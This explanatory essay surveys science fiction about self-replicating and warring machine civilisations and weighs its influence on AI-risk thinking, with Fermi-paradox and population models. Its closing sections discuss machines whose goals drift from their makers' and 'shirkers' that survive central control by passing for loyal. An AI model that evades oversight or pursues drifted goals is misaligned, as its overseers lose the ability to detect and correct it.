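# Science fiction about machine civilisations at war, and its influence on thinking about AI risk

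## The stories, and what it would mean for them to have influenced anyone

Science fiction about machine civilisations consists of novels, short stories, films and television series, mostly from the mid-twentieth century onwards, in which machines outlive or escape their makers and go to war. A machine civilisation is a lasting society or population of machines that acts, maintains itself and pursues goals without its makers. In some stories it fights living things, and in others it fights other machines. The subject has drawn attention outside literature because people who study artificial intelligence (AI) professionally now argue about whether advanced systems could escape human control, and parts of that argument are much like the plots of the novels. This similarity alone does not show whether either influenced the other.

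Many of the machines in these stories reproduce. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local materials, such as the rock and metal of an asteroid. It is also called a "von Neumann probe", after the mathematician John von Neumann, who in lectures in 1948 and 1949 described a machine that assembles a duplicate of itself from a store of parts, then copies its instruction tape into the duplicate so that the duplicate can reproduce too. If every probe makes one copy per round, a single probe becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, so a writer can start with one machine and still threaten a galaxy. A berserker, named after the machines in the American writer Fred Saberhagen's stories, is a self-replicating machine built or altered to destroy life.

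Berserkers could be rather stupid machines in very large numbers, but other stories depend on a machine's intelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition doesn't specify what such a mind runs on or assume that it is hostile, and a single program that never copies itself could meet it.

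AI safety researchers work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. One estimate put their number at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. In a field that small, a novel that reached a few dozen of the right readers could have considerable influence, which a survey of the general public would not detect.

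### Who fights whom

The most familiar stories set machines against all life. Saberhagen's first berserker story, "Fortress Ship" (*If*, January 1963), introduced automated warships that can kill everything living on a planet. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Berserkers* names two precursors from 1948. One is Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense", about a doomsday machine that has survived an ancient interstellar war. The other is the story that Arthur C. Clarke later expanded into *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a disembodied artificial mind seems unable to tolerate even matter. The successors are more numerous. Gregory Benford's *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) began a long series about hostile machine intelligences. In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), machines deceive the people of Earth and then destroy the planet. Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000) introduced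 the Inhibitors, whose attacks serve a very long-term plan that may even be benevolent.

Fewer stories are about machines fighting other machines. In *The Invincible*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a spaceship's crew lands on a planet where swarms of tiny machines have outlasted their rivals in a long evolutionary war. The essay *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* dates the book to 1964. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, human researchers release the Blight, an ancient hostile superintelligence, which is opposed by the Countermeasure, a program that exists to stop it. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* notes that humans play a very minor part in the conflict.

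In other stories, machine factions quarrel and people have to live between them. Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) has a community of AIs, the TechnoCore, whose factions disagree about whether humanity should survive. The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) follows two surveillance systems, the Machine and Samaritan, which fight each other largely through the people who serve them.

Pure wars between machine civilisations are rarer in fiction than stories in which machines threaten life. Even Lem and Vinge show their wars through human characters. This comparison rests on a general impression of the genre, which has many successors to the berserker, and not on a count of titles. One likely reason for the imbalance is that a war with no living party gives readers nobody to fear for. When a journalist or researcher mentions *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a machine that comes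 from a future war against humanity, that is evidence about the influence of stories in which machines attack people, not about the influence of Lem's swarms or Vinge's Blight.

### Four kinds of influence

A story can influence thinking about AI in four ways. It can supply a word, frame a question, draw someone into the field, or change what someone believes is likely. Evidence of one kind of influence is weak evidence of the others. Nearly everyone uses the word "robot", for example, but hardly any of them have seen the play it comes from, so the word's popularity doesn't show that the play changed their beliefs.

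Influence on vocabulary is the easiest kind to check, because dated texts record it. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The Internet Archive (2021) reported that a first edition from 1920 has "robot" in an English subtitle on its title page, three years before scholars had thought the word first appeared. An earlier use outside fiction would count against a claim that fiction supplied a word, and "singularity" comes close to being such a case. The novelist Vinge gave the word its present sense, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people. But the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short opinion piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and he later recalled using the phrase on a scientific panel the year before. Von Neumann had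 spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs decades earlier, though Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress that runs too fast to follow, without any greater-than-human intelligence behind it. Vinge did connect the idea to writing fiction, complaining in *Omni* that the prospect made it impossible to write a realistic interstellar future.

Influence on framing is harder to establish. A frame affects which question people ask first, such as whether a machine will rebel before whether its owner will misuse it. In MIT Media Lab's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, recalls that every early article about its work on the subject had a Terminator in it. "Every" may be an exaggeration, and the remark concerns what editors chose to print, not what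 readers concluded. Jordan analysed references to science fiction in research papers and found them mainly in opinion pieces, where writers most often used them for inspiration. Jordan also found that films were cited more often than books. An analysis like this shows that researchers refer to the stories, but not whether a story shaped the question or was added afterwards to liven up the introduction.

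Interviews can get closer if they separate what people imagine from what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied a technical subject. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of likelihood, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, and about a third of all the students used a film title as shorthand for a whole scenario ("Like the Matrix!"). The students' good futures were briefer and vaguer than their bad ones, often little more than a smarter vacuum cleaner. Although the films gave students something to picture, most did not expect the bad futures to happen as the films depict them.

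The claim that these stories shaped how people frame AI risk would be weaker if people who had never encountered them framed it the same way. Such people are hard to find. One of the students had not seen *The Terminator* but still reported its influence. Another, who didn't watch science fiction, knew the takeover plots from other people and from internet jokes. The remaining option is to compare with earlier periods, or with writers who framed the question the same way before the films existed.

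The evidence that a story drew someone into the field is mostly what that person remembers. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes interviews with 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom, one of whom named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Fleischmann and Templeton, in *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, interviewed 14 people at a NASA research centre and sorted the influences on their careers into ten groups, including science fiction, the space programme, family and friends, the job market and luck. They concede that nobody can reliably separate such influences in retrospect, and that 14 interviews cannot show how common any of them is.

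Both studies also leave out people who read the stories and did not become scientists, and more interviews of the same kind would not fix this. A child who already likes machines may well pick up Asimov and later study engineering, in which case the interest led to the reading. Sometimes people read the fiction because of their work. Dillon mentions a major British AI centre with communal areas named after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there who took the names as a sign that she ought to read both writers. Better evidence would be a letter or diary from the time, or a person who can say what they had planned to do before they read the book. Evidence that they were already on their way into the field would count against the claim that the book led them there.

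A change of belief about what is likely matters most for policy, and it is the hardest of the four to show, because the story must have caused the person to change their estimate. An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning some people to read or watch the story and the rest to something unrelated, then asking everyone how probable the outcome is. Ideally, the experimenter asks again some weeks later to see whether any difference has lasted. Random assignment is needed because people normally choose what they read. If a survey finds that science fiction fans worry more about AI, it can't show whether the books made them worry or whether people who already worried chose the books.

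Self-report is unreliable here, whether people deny being influenced or claim that they were. Eight of Vicsek and Pinter's students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. If an experiment found no difference between the groups, that would be evidence against the claim that science fiction makes people more worried about AI, at least for the story it used. A lasting shift towards a more favourable view would also be evidence against it. Vicsek and Pinter found a few students who had come to see AI more favourably because the films were so gloomy.

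There is less evidence about AI researchers. *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard's pilot study based on the British interviews, lists six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of possible futures. None of these is a change in what researchers think is probable. Modelling futures comes closest, but a person can explore a future in detail without coming to think it more likely.

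### Ideas that fiction took from science

A resemblance between a story and a later scientific argument proves little about influence if scientists reached the idea on their own or the writer got it from them. As Dillon notes, Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, though it is the stock example of fiction inspiring technology. She considers claims of direct influence rarely sound and often apocryphal. Her better example is Clarke's fictional space elevator, which led the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months working with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on a way to haul things into space, without success.

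Von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing machines some fourteen years before Saberhagen's first berserker story, so he cannot have got the idea from it. The dates don't show whether Saberhagen got anything from von Neumann.

The idea that machines might take over has a more complicated history, passing from biology to satire to computing within ninety years. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". It applied the new theory of natural selection to machinery and argued that machines could come to surpass people, as IFLScience's *In 1863 Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise And Rule Over Humanity* recounts. Butler reworked the theme in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, and referred to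 *Erewhon* in the same sentence. (Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of ideas about AI risk, quotes the sentence without that reference. Omissions like this can hide fiction's influence.) Turing's reference is good evidence that Butler gave him a way to frame the idea, but poor evidence that Butler changed any of his estimates, because Turing also gave a reason that does not depend on the novel, which was that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers.

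It is similarly unclear whether science fiction influenced the mathematician I. J. Good (1966). Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. He called this process an intelligence explosion. He then remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He thus acknowledged that the idea already appeared in fiction, but he did not say that he had learned it there.

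Nearly thirty years later, the novelist Vinge (1993) in turn credited the mathematicians, quoting both von Neumann and Good as forerunners in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He may have borrowed in part from them, but he later said that he had looked for precursors while preparing the paper, about a decade after he began to use the term "singularity". He may therefore have discovered them only after having the idea himself.

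The independent origin of an idea is a serious objection to the claim that a story gave scientists a belief or a frame. It barely weakens the claim that a story drew someone into the field, since a teenager can be won over by a novel whose central idea came from a lecture. Fiction may have brought thousands of people an argument that a handful of mathematicians had worked out first. Language limited whom a book could reach, however. Lem discussed the future of machine intelligence at length in *Summa Technologiae*, a work of non-fiction from the 1960s, but no complete English translation existed until 2014, so few English-speaking researchers can have taken their ideas from it before then.

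## Ancient weapons that destroy life

Fred Saberhagen's life-destroying berserkers are doomsday weapons left over from a war between two species, both now extinct, and they can repair, copy and improve themselves. In the series, a species whom later characters know only as the Builders made the machines to wipe out a rival, the Red Race, at about the time of Earth's Old Stone Age. The machines did so and then killed the Builders too, either because the Builders had never made themselves safe from attack or because a malfunction removed the safeguard. (The extinction isn't quite complete. In *Berserker Kill*, from 1993, a few Builders turn up in suspended animation.)

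The first berserker story, *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), originally titled "Fortress Ship", describes one of many lifeless fortresses left over from a war between unknown empires. In two days it could turn the surface of an inhabited planet into a cloud of dust and steam a hundred miles deep. Its makers meant it as a random factor in their war, so it followed no predictable tactics. The series later explained that radioactive decay drives the machine's decisions, so an enemy who obtained its program still couldn't predict its next move. The series also has automated bases, some as big as asteroids, that build more berserkers, including deadlier ones, as needed, and these bases came to matter more to astronomers than the firepower.

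Saberhagen invented the berserkers on the spur of the moment because he needed an enemy for a puzzle story, in which a man has to fool a machine that is trying to find out whether anyone aboard a ship is conscious. Unlike the robots in the usual rebellion story, the berserkers go on carrying out their orders, far too broadly, after everyone who could have called them off is dead.

### Grey goo and broken probes

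Grey goo is a different danger from berserkers, though people often confuse the two. It is what would result if self-copying nanomachines escaped and could feed on living things. The phrase comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), a non-fiction book by the nanotechnology pioneer K. Eric Drexler about machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. Drexler imagined a replicator in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion replicators. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals did not run out long before then.

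Grey goo destroys life only because living things contain material it can use, and it would stop where that material ran out. A berserker is built to destroy life, and would cross empty space to reach a planet with nothing worth mining if anything there was alive. A replicator can't become grey goo if it depends on an ingredient found only in the laboratory, but that safeguard wouldn't fix the Builders' mistake, which was the purpose they gave their machines.

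"I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'," Drexler said in 2004, because he thought it had stirred up public fears and hindered research on nanotechnology that doesn't replicate. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. By then the press had written a good deal about grey goo, and the Prince of Wales had asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to look into the risks of nanotechnology. The Society's report, in July 2004, concluded that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. Grey goo shows that a vivid phrase can spread a fear of runaway machines without a story behind it. Drexler had given the idea two paragraphs and a note, and the magazine *Omni* brought it to a mass readership in November 1986.

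An ordinary probe that malfunctions becomes a berserker only if the change gives it the aim of destroying life. Copying errors accumulate over generations, and most would presumably leave a probe that works badly or not at all. Some might produce a probe that uses other probes, or an inhabited planet, as raw material, which is closer to grey goo. In "The Changeling", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, a probe from Earth acquires a berserker's aim, though it does not reproduce. An accident gives it the task of sterilising whatever is imperfect, and it kills everything it meets on the way home.

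### How the idea reached astronomy

Fermi's paradox is that other civilisations should have had ample time to spread across the Galaxy, given its age and size, yet there is no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?" Writers disagree about who first made a proper argument of it. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) credits Michael Hart, who reasoned in 1975 that extraterrestrials are not here and therefore do not exist. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, names the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who discussed the problem in print in the 1930s.

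Hart was thinking of living colonists and wrote only one sentence about robots. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with von Neumann probes, which made the argument much harder to rebut. The makers would need to build only a handful of probes, and Tipler thought these would fill the Galaxy in 300 million years, about a fifteenth of the age of the Earth, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Other civilisations have probably had a head start, since Ćirković cites calculations that the Galaxy's Earth-like planets are on average nearly two billion years older than Earth. The Hart-Tipler argument is that no other technological species has ever existed in the Galaxy, because any such species would sooner or later have launched probes that reached Earth long ago, and none has arrived.

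Tipler published a short version for physicists in April 1981, and Physics Today printed several pages of replies in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Two of them suggested how a probe might become something like a berserker. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued from thermodynamics that no copying process is free of error, so the instruction that keeps probes from consuming one another must eventually fail. Gregory Benford, a novelist and physicist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that cosmic rays would alter the machines' instructions and that one of them might return home deranged and destroy the biosphere. He added that science fiction had explored such ideas for decades.

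The Nadjs mentioned no story, so the worry about probes that go wrong also reached science independently of Saberhagen. Fiction's influence is easier to see in the idea of probes built as weapons. *The Great Silence*, by the American astronomer and novelist David Brin (1983), listed "deadly probes" among possible answers to the paradox. It appeared in the same journal as Hart's and Tipler's papers. Brin's *Xenology*, a popular account of the same questions, traces the idea to both physics and science fiction, and names Saberhagen's berserkers and a variant by Benford. That acknowledgement is good evidence of influence, although a novelist may have been readier than other astronomers to credit the genre. The answer is now usually called the berserker hypothesis. Fiction clearly supplied the name and probably suggested the possibility. Benford and Brin, who did most to bring the idea from fiction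 into science, worked in both fields.

### The deadly-probes argument

Brin judged answers to the paradox by a rule he called non-exclusiveness, which holds that species will differ in their behaviour unless something makes them conform. If every civilisation but one destroyed itself in a nuclear war, the survivor could still fill the Galaxy. Self-destruction therefore explains the silence only if it happens without exception, on planets that have had no contact with each other. Deadly probes avoid this problem because a single launch could silence every civilisation. But the argument needs five premises, and critics have disputed each of them.

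It starts by allowing that technological species arise fairly often. Astronomers usually discuss this with an equation devised by Frank Drake, a founder of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations that could be communicating now. R is the number of stars formed per year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets around each. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets that go on to develop life, intelligence and radio. L is the average lifetime of a civilisation in years. Drake's own guesses for the first six terms were 1, ½, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which multiply to 1, so N equals L. If civilisations last a million years, there are a million of them. Deadly probes would shorten L without changing the other terms. If they destroy each civilisation a century after its first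 broadcast, only 100 remain, scattered among a hundred billion stars or more. The biologist Leonard Ornstein, also writing in Physics Today, thought Drake's guesses were wildly generous. His own, which he admitted were somewhat facetious, made the detection of another civilisation a trillion times less likely. If he was anywhere near right, the silence can be explained without deadly probes.

Someone must also launch the probes. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's paper, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. A probe sent to explore could also become destructive if it mutated. Drake objected that, by his calculation, a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need at least 10²² joules, about as much energy as the United States produced from all sources in a century. Tipler answered that a much slower probe, at 30 kilometres per second,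 would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars.

Carl Sagan and William Newman objected instead that the probes are too dangerous for anyone sensible to build. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports that they calculated that unchecked copying from one probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years, and concluded that any species clever enough to make one would see the danger and refrain. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, the astronomer Duncan Forgan (2019) doubts that a ban would hold, since civilisations are seldom united and a small group could eventually build a probe despite one. Sagan and Newman's argument gives careful explorers a reason not to build probes, but it is much weaker when applied to a species that wants a weapon. The two also accept that the probes would be as dangerous as Brin's argument requires.

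The probes then have to keep copying themselves from star to star, perhaps for hundreds of millions of years. The physicist Jonathan Katz objected in 1982 that no existing machine was any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. That objection is weaker now. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes electric motors that engineers have already 3D-printed and could eventually make from materials found around other stars. Copying errors are a more lasting problem for the argument. If an error can turn an exploring probe into a killer, later errors can make its descendants harmless again, and over enough generations the Galaxy might contain a mixture of killer and harmless probes.

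Next, the probes must find young civilisations and destroy them promptly. Saberhagen's machines fail this test because they kill anything that lives, and the Earth has had life for more than three billion years without a visit. In the version Brin describes, the probes home in on new radio traffic, so they would ignore a planet of bacteria or dinosaurs. But people have been broadcasting for about a century, and if there were a probe in every planetary system, as the argument seems to require, the attack should already have come. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2013 that even slowly replicating berserkers, if they could destroy civilisations elsewhere, would very probably have destroyed this one. Spacing the probes further apart would delay the attack. If the nearest were 50 light-years away and travelled at a tenth of the speed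 of light, the signal would take 50 years to reach it and the probe would take 500 to get here. But the probes would then no longer fill the Galaxy, and other civilisations would have the same 550 years in which to make themselves noticed.

One possible reply is that survival is poor evidence of safety, because only survivors are around to consider the question. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) applies this reasoning on a far larger scale, modelling waves of self-replicating technology that spread between galaxies and leave behind them places where observers can't arise. In the version explained in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if one had started for every 240,000 galaxies. Observers would necessarily find themselves in the other half. Kipping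 doesn't think this settles the matter, because the half-full stage is brief. Also, if such waves almost never start, technological species may almost never evolve either, which would make it odd that there is one here.

Finally, the argument requires the probes to stay hidden. A population that draws its resources from asteroids should leave marks on them, and nobody has found any. Forgan notes that the possible hiding places in the Solar System are getting fewer. Centauri Dreams stresses how much of it remains unsearched, though searches of the Lagrange points, where a probe could easily hold its position near the Earth, have found nothing. The absence of the probes' makers also needs an explanation. Ćirković thinks they would have to have vanished, as Saberhagen's Builders did, or gone into hiding.

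Brin concluded that only two answers were wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness, and called them "depressing to consider" in the passage that Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprints. One was deadly probes. The other was "Ecological Holocaust", his name for waves of settlers stripping planet after planet and leaving a wasteland. His test eliminates answers but doesn't measure how probable the remaining ones are. Ćirković agrees that deadly probes do well on non-exclusiveness but prefers an explanation that does equally well, in which gamma-ray bursts or similar events repeatedly set back the development of life across much of the Galaxy. Astronomers have observed gamma-ray bursts but not deadly probes. Berserkers became one of the answers astronomers consider, but there is little sign that the idea changed anyone's estimate much.

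### Probes that hunt other probes

The cannibal probes in the Nadjs' letter lead to another answer to the paradox, and it has the advantage that someone can calculate with it. Perhaps some probes mutate and begin to consume the rest, until so few are left that nobody notices them. Forgan tested this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. For a single star, with x prey probes and y predators, they are:

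dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K) − bxy

dy/dt = dxy − cy

Here a is the rate at which prey copy themselves, and K is the number of prey that the star's resources can support. The product xy measures how often the two kinds meet, while b sets how many prey those meetings remove and d sets how many new predators they produce. Predators break down at the rate c. Take a = 0.1, b = 0.001, c = 0.05, d = 0.0001 and K = 10,000. The populations stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The second equation gives x = c/d = 500, and putting that into the first gives y = (a/b)(1 − 500/10,000) = 100 × 0.95 = 95. The populations swing above and below these values before settling.

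Without predators there would be 10,000 prey. Predation removes 95% of them but leaves 500, because when prey become scarce, predators break down faster than they can replace themselves, and the prey recover. Deadlier predators wouldn't change this. If only b doubles, the prey still settle at 500, and the predators fall to between 47 and 48. To push the prey lower, the predators would have to last longer or get more offspring out of each kill. 500 probes around the Sun are nearly as much of a problem for the Hart-Tipler argument as 10,000, since a single one would show that somebody had built it.

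Forgan ran the equations on a network of 500 stars in a belt between roughly 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the Galaxy. He joined the stars by the shortest set of links that connects them all, and added terms for probes arriving and leaving. More probes left a star when it held more of them, when they travelled faster, and when the next star was closer. Each star could support 20,000 prey, and only one star had any probes at the start. When every star had the same settings, the predator and prey populations rose and fell about every nine million years, and the swings died away. Cutting the traffic between stars by a factor of a million meant the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but their final sizes were much the same. When copying rates differed from star to star, the swings never died out. When resources differed, the prey did somewhat better.

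Large numbers of prey survived in every run, and Forgan concluded that predation is "weak at best" as an answer to the paradox. He acknowledges that in his model the stars don't move, the raw materials never run out, and predators don't eat each other, but he doesn't think that removing any of these simplifications would change the result. Observation could do little to correct his settings, because people have been searching for less than a century and the populations change over millions of years.

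Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, dispute a more basic assumption, that predators die out without prey. Foxes starve without rabbits because they can't eat grass, but a predator probe descends from machines that could mine asteroids, and a mutation that stops it from recognising its relatives probably wouldn't remove that ability. They therefore gave the predators a growth term of their own, along with a small one for prey that mutate into predators. Suppose we add only the growth term to the example above, and mining lets predators increase at a rate of 0.09. They break down at a rate of only 0.05, so they multiply even when there is nothing to hunt. Once there are more than 100 predators, they destroy prey faster than the prey can copy themselves, and the prey population declines towards zero.

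In this model the original probes die out and their mutant descendants fill the Galaxy at about the rate the originals would have managed, so the paradox is as bad as before. Chen and colleagues warn engineers that a seemingly prudent safeguard, programming a probe to stop foraging once it no longer recognises its relatives, makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both foraging and recognition. The result would be a predator that can live only on other probes, which is the case in which the population stops growing exponentially. Their assumption about mining is the more plausible one, since eating other probes may be efficient without being the only way to live. Both papers still find that plenty of machines are left whichever kind of probe wins, which is what matters for Fermi's question.

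Neither model tests the berserker hypothesis, because both are about machines that hunt other machines, while Brin's probes hunt civilisations. Forgan's predators starve when their prey run low, which keeps the prey from dying out. A deadly probe doesn't need civilisations to sustain it, because it can take metal from asteroids and wait beside a quiet star for as long as it keeps working. Unlike prey probes, civilisations don't have to descend from survivors, and a new one can evolve on a planet that has never had one. The number that exist at a given time would depend on how often they arise and how soon the probes reach them, as in the calculation with Drake's equation, which includes no effect that protects civilisations when only a few remain.

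## Machines that evolve by fighting one another

Saberhagen's berserkers become deadlier because their bases deliberately build deadlier models. In other stories, machines improve through combat. The poorer designs are destroyed, the better ones leave more copies, and the survivors eventually behave in ways nobody planned.

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war when the American side brings in "claws", small robots with spinning blades that home in on the warmth of living bodies. Automatic factories deep underground make them. Technicians at a base on the Moon work on the designs at first, but people keep well away from the factories, which eventually begin to produce new models unaided. The new models look human. One, a wounded soldier on a crutch, begs for shelter and, once inside a bunker, lets the others in. A more effective model,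 a small boy with a teddy bear, follows soldiers home. American troops wear radiation tabs that disable the old claws, but the new models have lead linings and kill soldiers on both sides.

An American major survives for a while with three people from the Soviet side, two of whom turn out to be machines. One of the machines, Tasso, uses a powerful bomb against the other models. At the end, as a line of identical Tassos closes in on him, the major realises that a factory must have designed the bomb to destroy other models, and that the machines have started to make weapons against each other.

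Dick explains only part of the mechanism. Each model gets past defences that stopped an earlier one, but he doesn't describe how a factory gets information about which models succeed, or why the factories became rivals. Tasso says that each variety comes from a different factory and that they don't seem to work together. But Tasso is not a reliable witness, and in the last scene boys, soldiers and Tassos advance on the major together. The major wonders whether the claws are a new species replacing mankind, while a Polish soldier insists that they are "machines with a job". The soldier seems to be right about their goal, since the claws still hunt people, although they now hunt one another too.

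Dick returned to the idea in "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories set up during a war keep delivering goods after it ends, using up resources the survivors need. The survivors trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. In the ruins of one factory, they find a hidden level still running and sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories.

Design plays a much smaller part in Lem's *The Invincible*. A heavily armed spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship. The crew come to suspect that an alien expedition left robots there long ago, and that these fought one another and evolved. The only survivors are stationary machines that resemble metal bushes and swarms of machines the size of insects. A single insect can do almost nothing, but when threatened, they gather into an enormous cloud and give off an electromagnetic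 surge that can erase a person's memory. The cloud reacts without planning, yet it has outlasted cleverer robots, and the crew can't defeat it either.

Biologists know of a reason why a crude design can beat a superior one, which they call survival of the flattest. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population whose offspring vary at random:

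λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here λ is the factor by which the population grows per generation, f_max is the number of offspring that a perfect specimen leaves, d is the number of ways a copy can vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical copying error to the error that the design can tolerate. Suppose a sophisticated robot leaves four offspring when perfect and a crude one leaves two, with d = 2. If the sophisticated robot can tolerate only errors of the typical size, ν is 1 and its population grows by a factor of 4 × 0.38, or about 1.5. If the crude robot can tolerate errors ten times as large, ν is 0.01 and the factor is 2 × 0.90, or 1.8. At those rates, the ratio of crude robots to sophisticated ones grows about thirtyfold in twenty generations. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Lem's outcome is therefore plausible for machines that copy themselves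 inaccurately, but the formula gives no reason to expect it when copying is accurate.

Later novels about ancient machines vary the same idea. In Benford's Galactic Center novels (1977–1995), machines that outlived their biological makers have built a civilisation in which they compete with each other and treat people as vermin. Reynolds's Inhibitors originated in a war among the Galaxy's first spacefaring species, but they have followed one plan for an immense time since, so they are a fictional example of machines whose goals did not drift.

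### The argument without the plots

Machines copy themselves, and the copies differ. They compete for metal, energy or territory, and some kinds leave more copies than others. Offspring resemble their parents, so whatever helps a machine survive and copy itself becomes more common. Obedience to the makers often doesn't help, so over many generations the machines' goals drift from the original ones.

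Nothing in this depends on biology. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit the difference. The Price equation, which Harris derives, then gives the change in the average value of any trait z from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

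Here f is the number of offspring, and f̄ is its average. The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring than average. In the last term, z′ is the offspring's value of the trait, and parents with more offspring have more weight.

Suppose 10% of a population of war machines have stopped spending effort on their makers' mission, and each of these shirkers leaves 1.2 offspring for every one a loyal machine leaves. Let z be 1 for a shirker and 0 for a loyal machine. If copying is perfect, the last term is zero. The average number of offspring is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02, so the shirkers' share rises from 10% to 0.12/1.02, or about 11.8%, in one generation. Shirkers become the majority after 13 generations, or after 76 if they start as one machine in a million.

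Selection of this kind would work against berserkers. Hunting down life takes time and fuel, so a machine that only mined asteroids should outbreed one that also sterilised planets, unless life threatened the machines. Berserkers left to evolve might well end up like Lem's insects, dangerous only to whoever disturbs them.

### Whether the machines could prevent it

Copying errors are the easiest source of variation to remove. The Nadjs were right that no copying process is perfect, but a machine can make errors arbitrarily rare by keeping spare copies. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being copied wrongly, a single copy of a trillion-bit program would contain about a million errors. If the machine makes three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, an error remains only where at least two copies are wrong, and the program would contain about three errors. With five copies,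 there would be about one error in every 100,000 programs. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which they wouldn't if the same burst of radiation hit all of them.

Deliberate redesign is harder to give up, because an enemy who always faces the same weapon will learn to beat it. It also works faster than mutation. One of Dick's disguised machines jokes that an ash-coloured lizard proves Lysenko right. Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. He was wrong about organisms, but a factory can build whatever one model learned into the next. The subtitle of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists Darwinian evolution, Lamarckian evolution (the inheritance of acquired traits) and agent-directed evolution as possibilities for AI.

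A careful machine could redesign its offspring's bodies and tactics while copying their goals exactly, which is more or less what the claws' factories do. To do this, the machine must be able to find and check those goals. Nobody can yet do that reliably in AI systems, because training spreads what a system learns across billions of numbers.

Exact copying doesn't end selection either. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Fitness in this model means success in obtaining that computing power. It need not rise, because if every AI designs one successor slightly worse than itself, the line declines. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself, the population ends up concentrated on the fittest designs it can reach. Faithful copying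 would protect the makers' goals only until a fitter rival appeared, after which it would preserve the goals of that rival.

Central control is a better safeguard. In the shirker example, an authority could shrink the shirkers' share by destroying slightly more than one in six of them each generation, before they reproduced. But it could destroy only those it recognised, so the surviving shirkers would increasingly be those that passed for loyal machines. Distance would also weaken control, because an authority 100 light-years away would learn of a deviation a century late.

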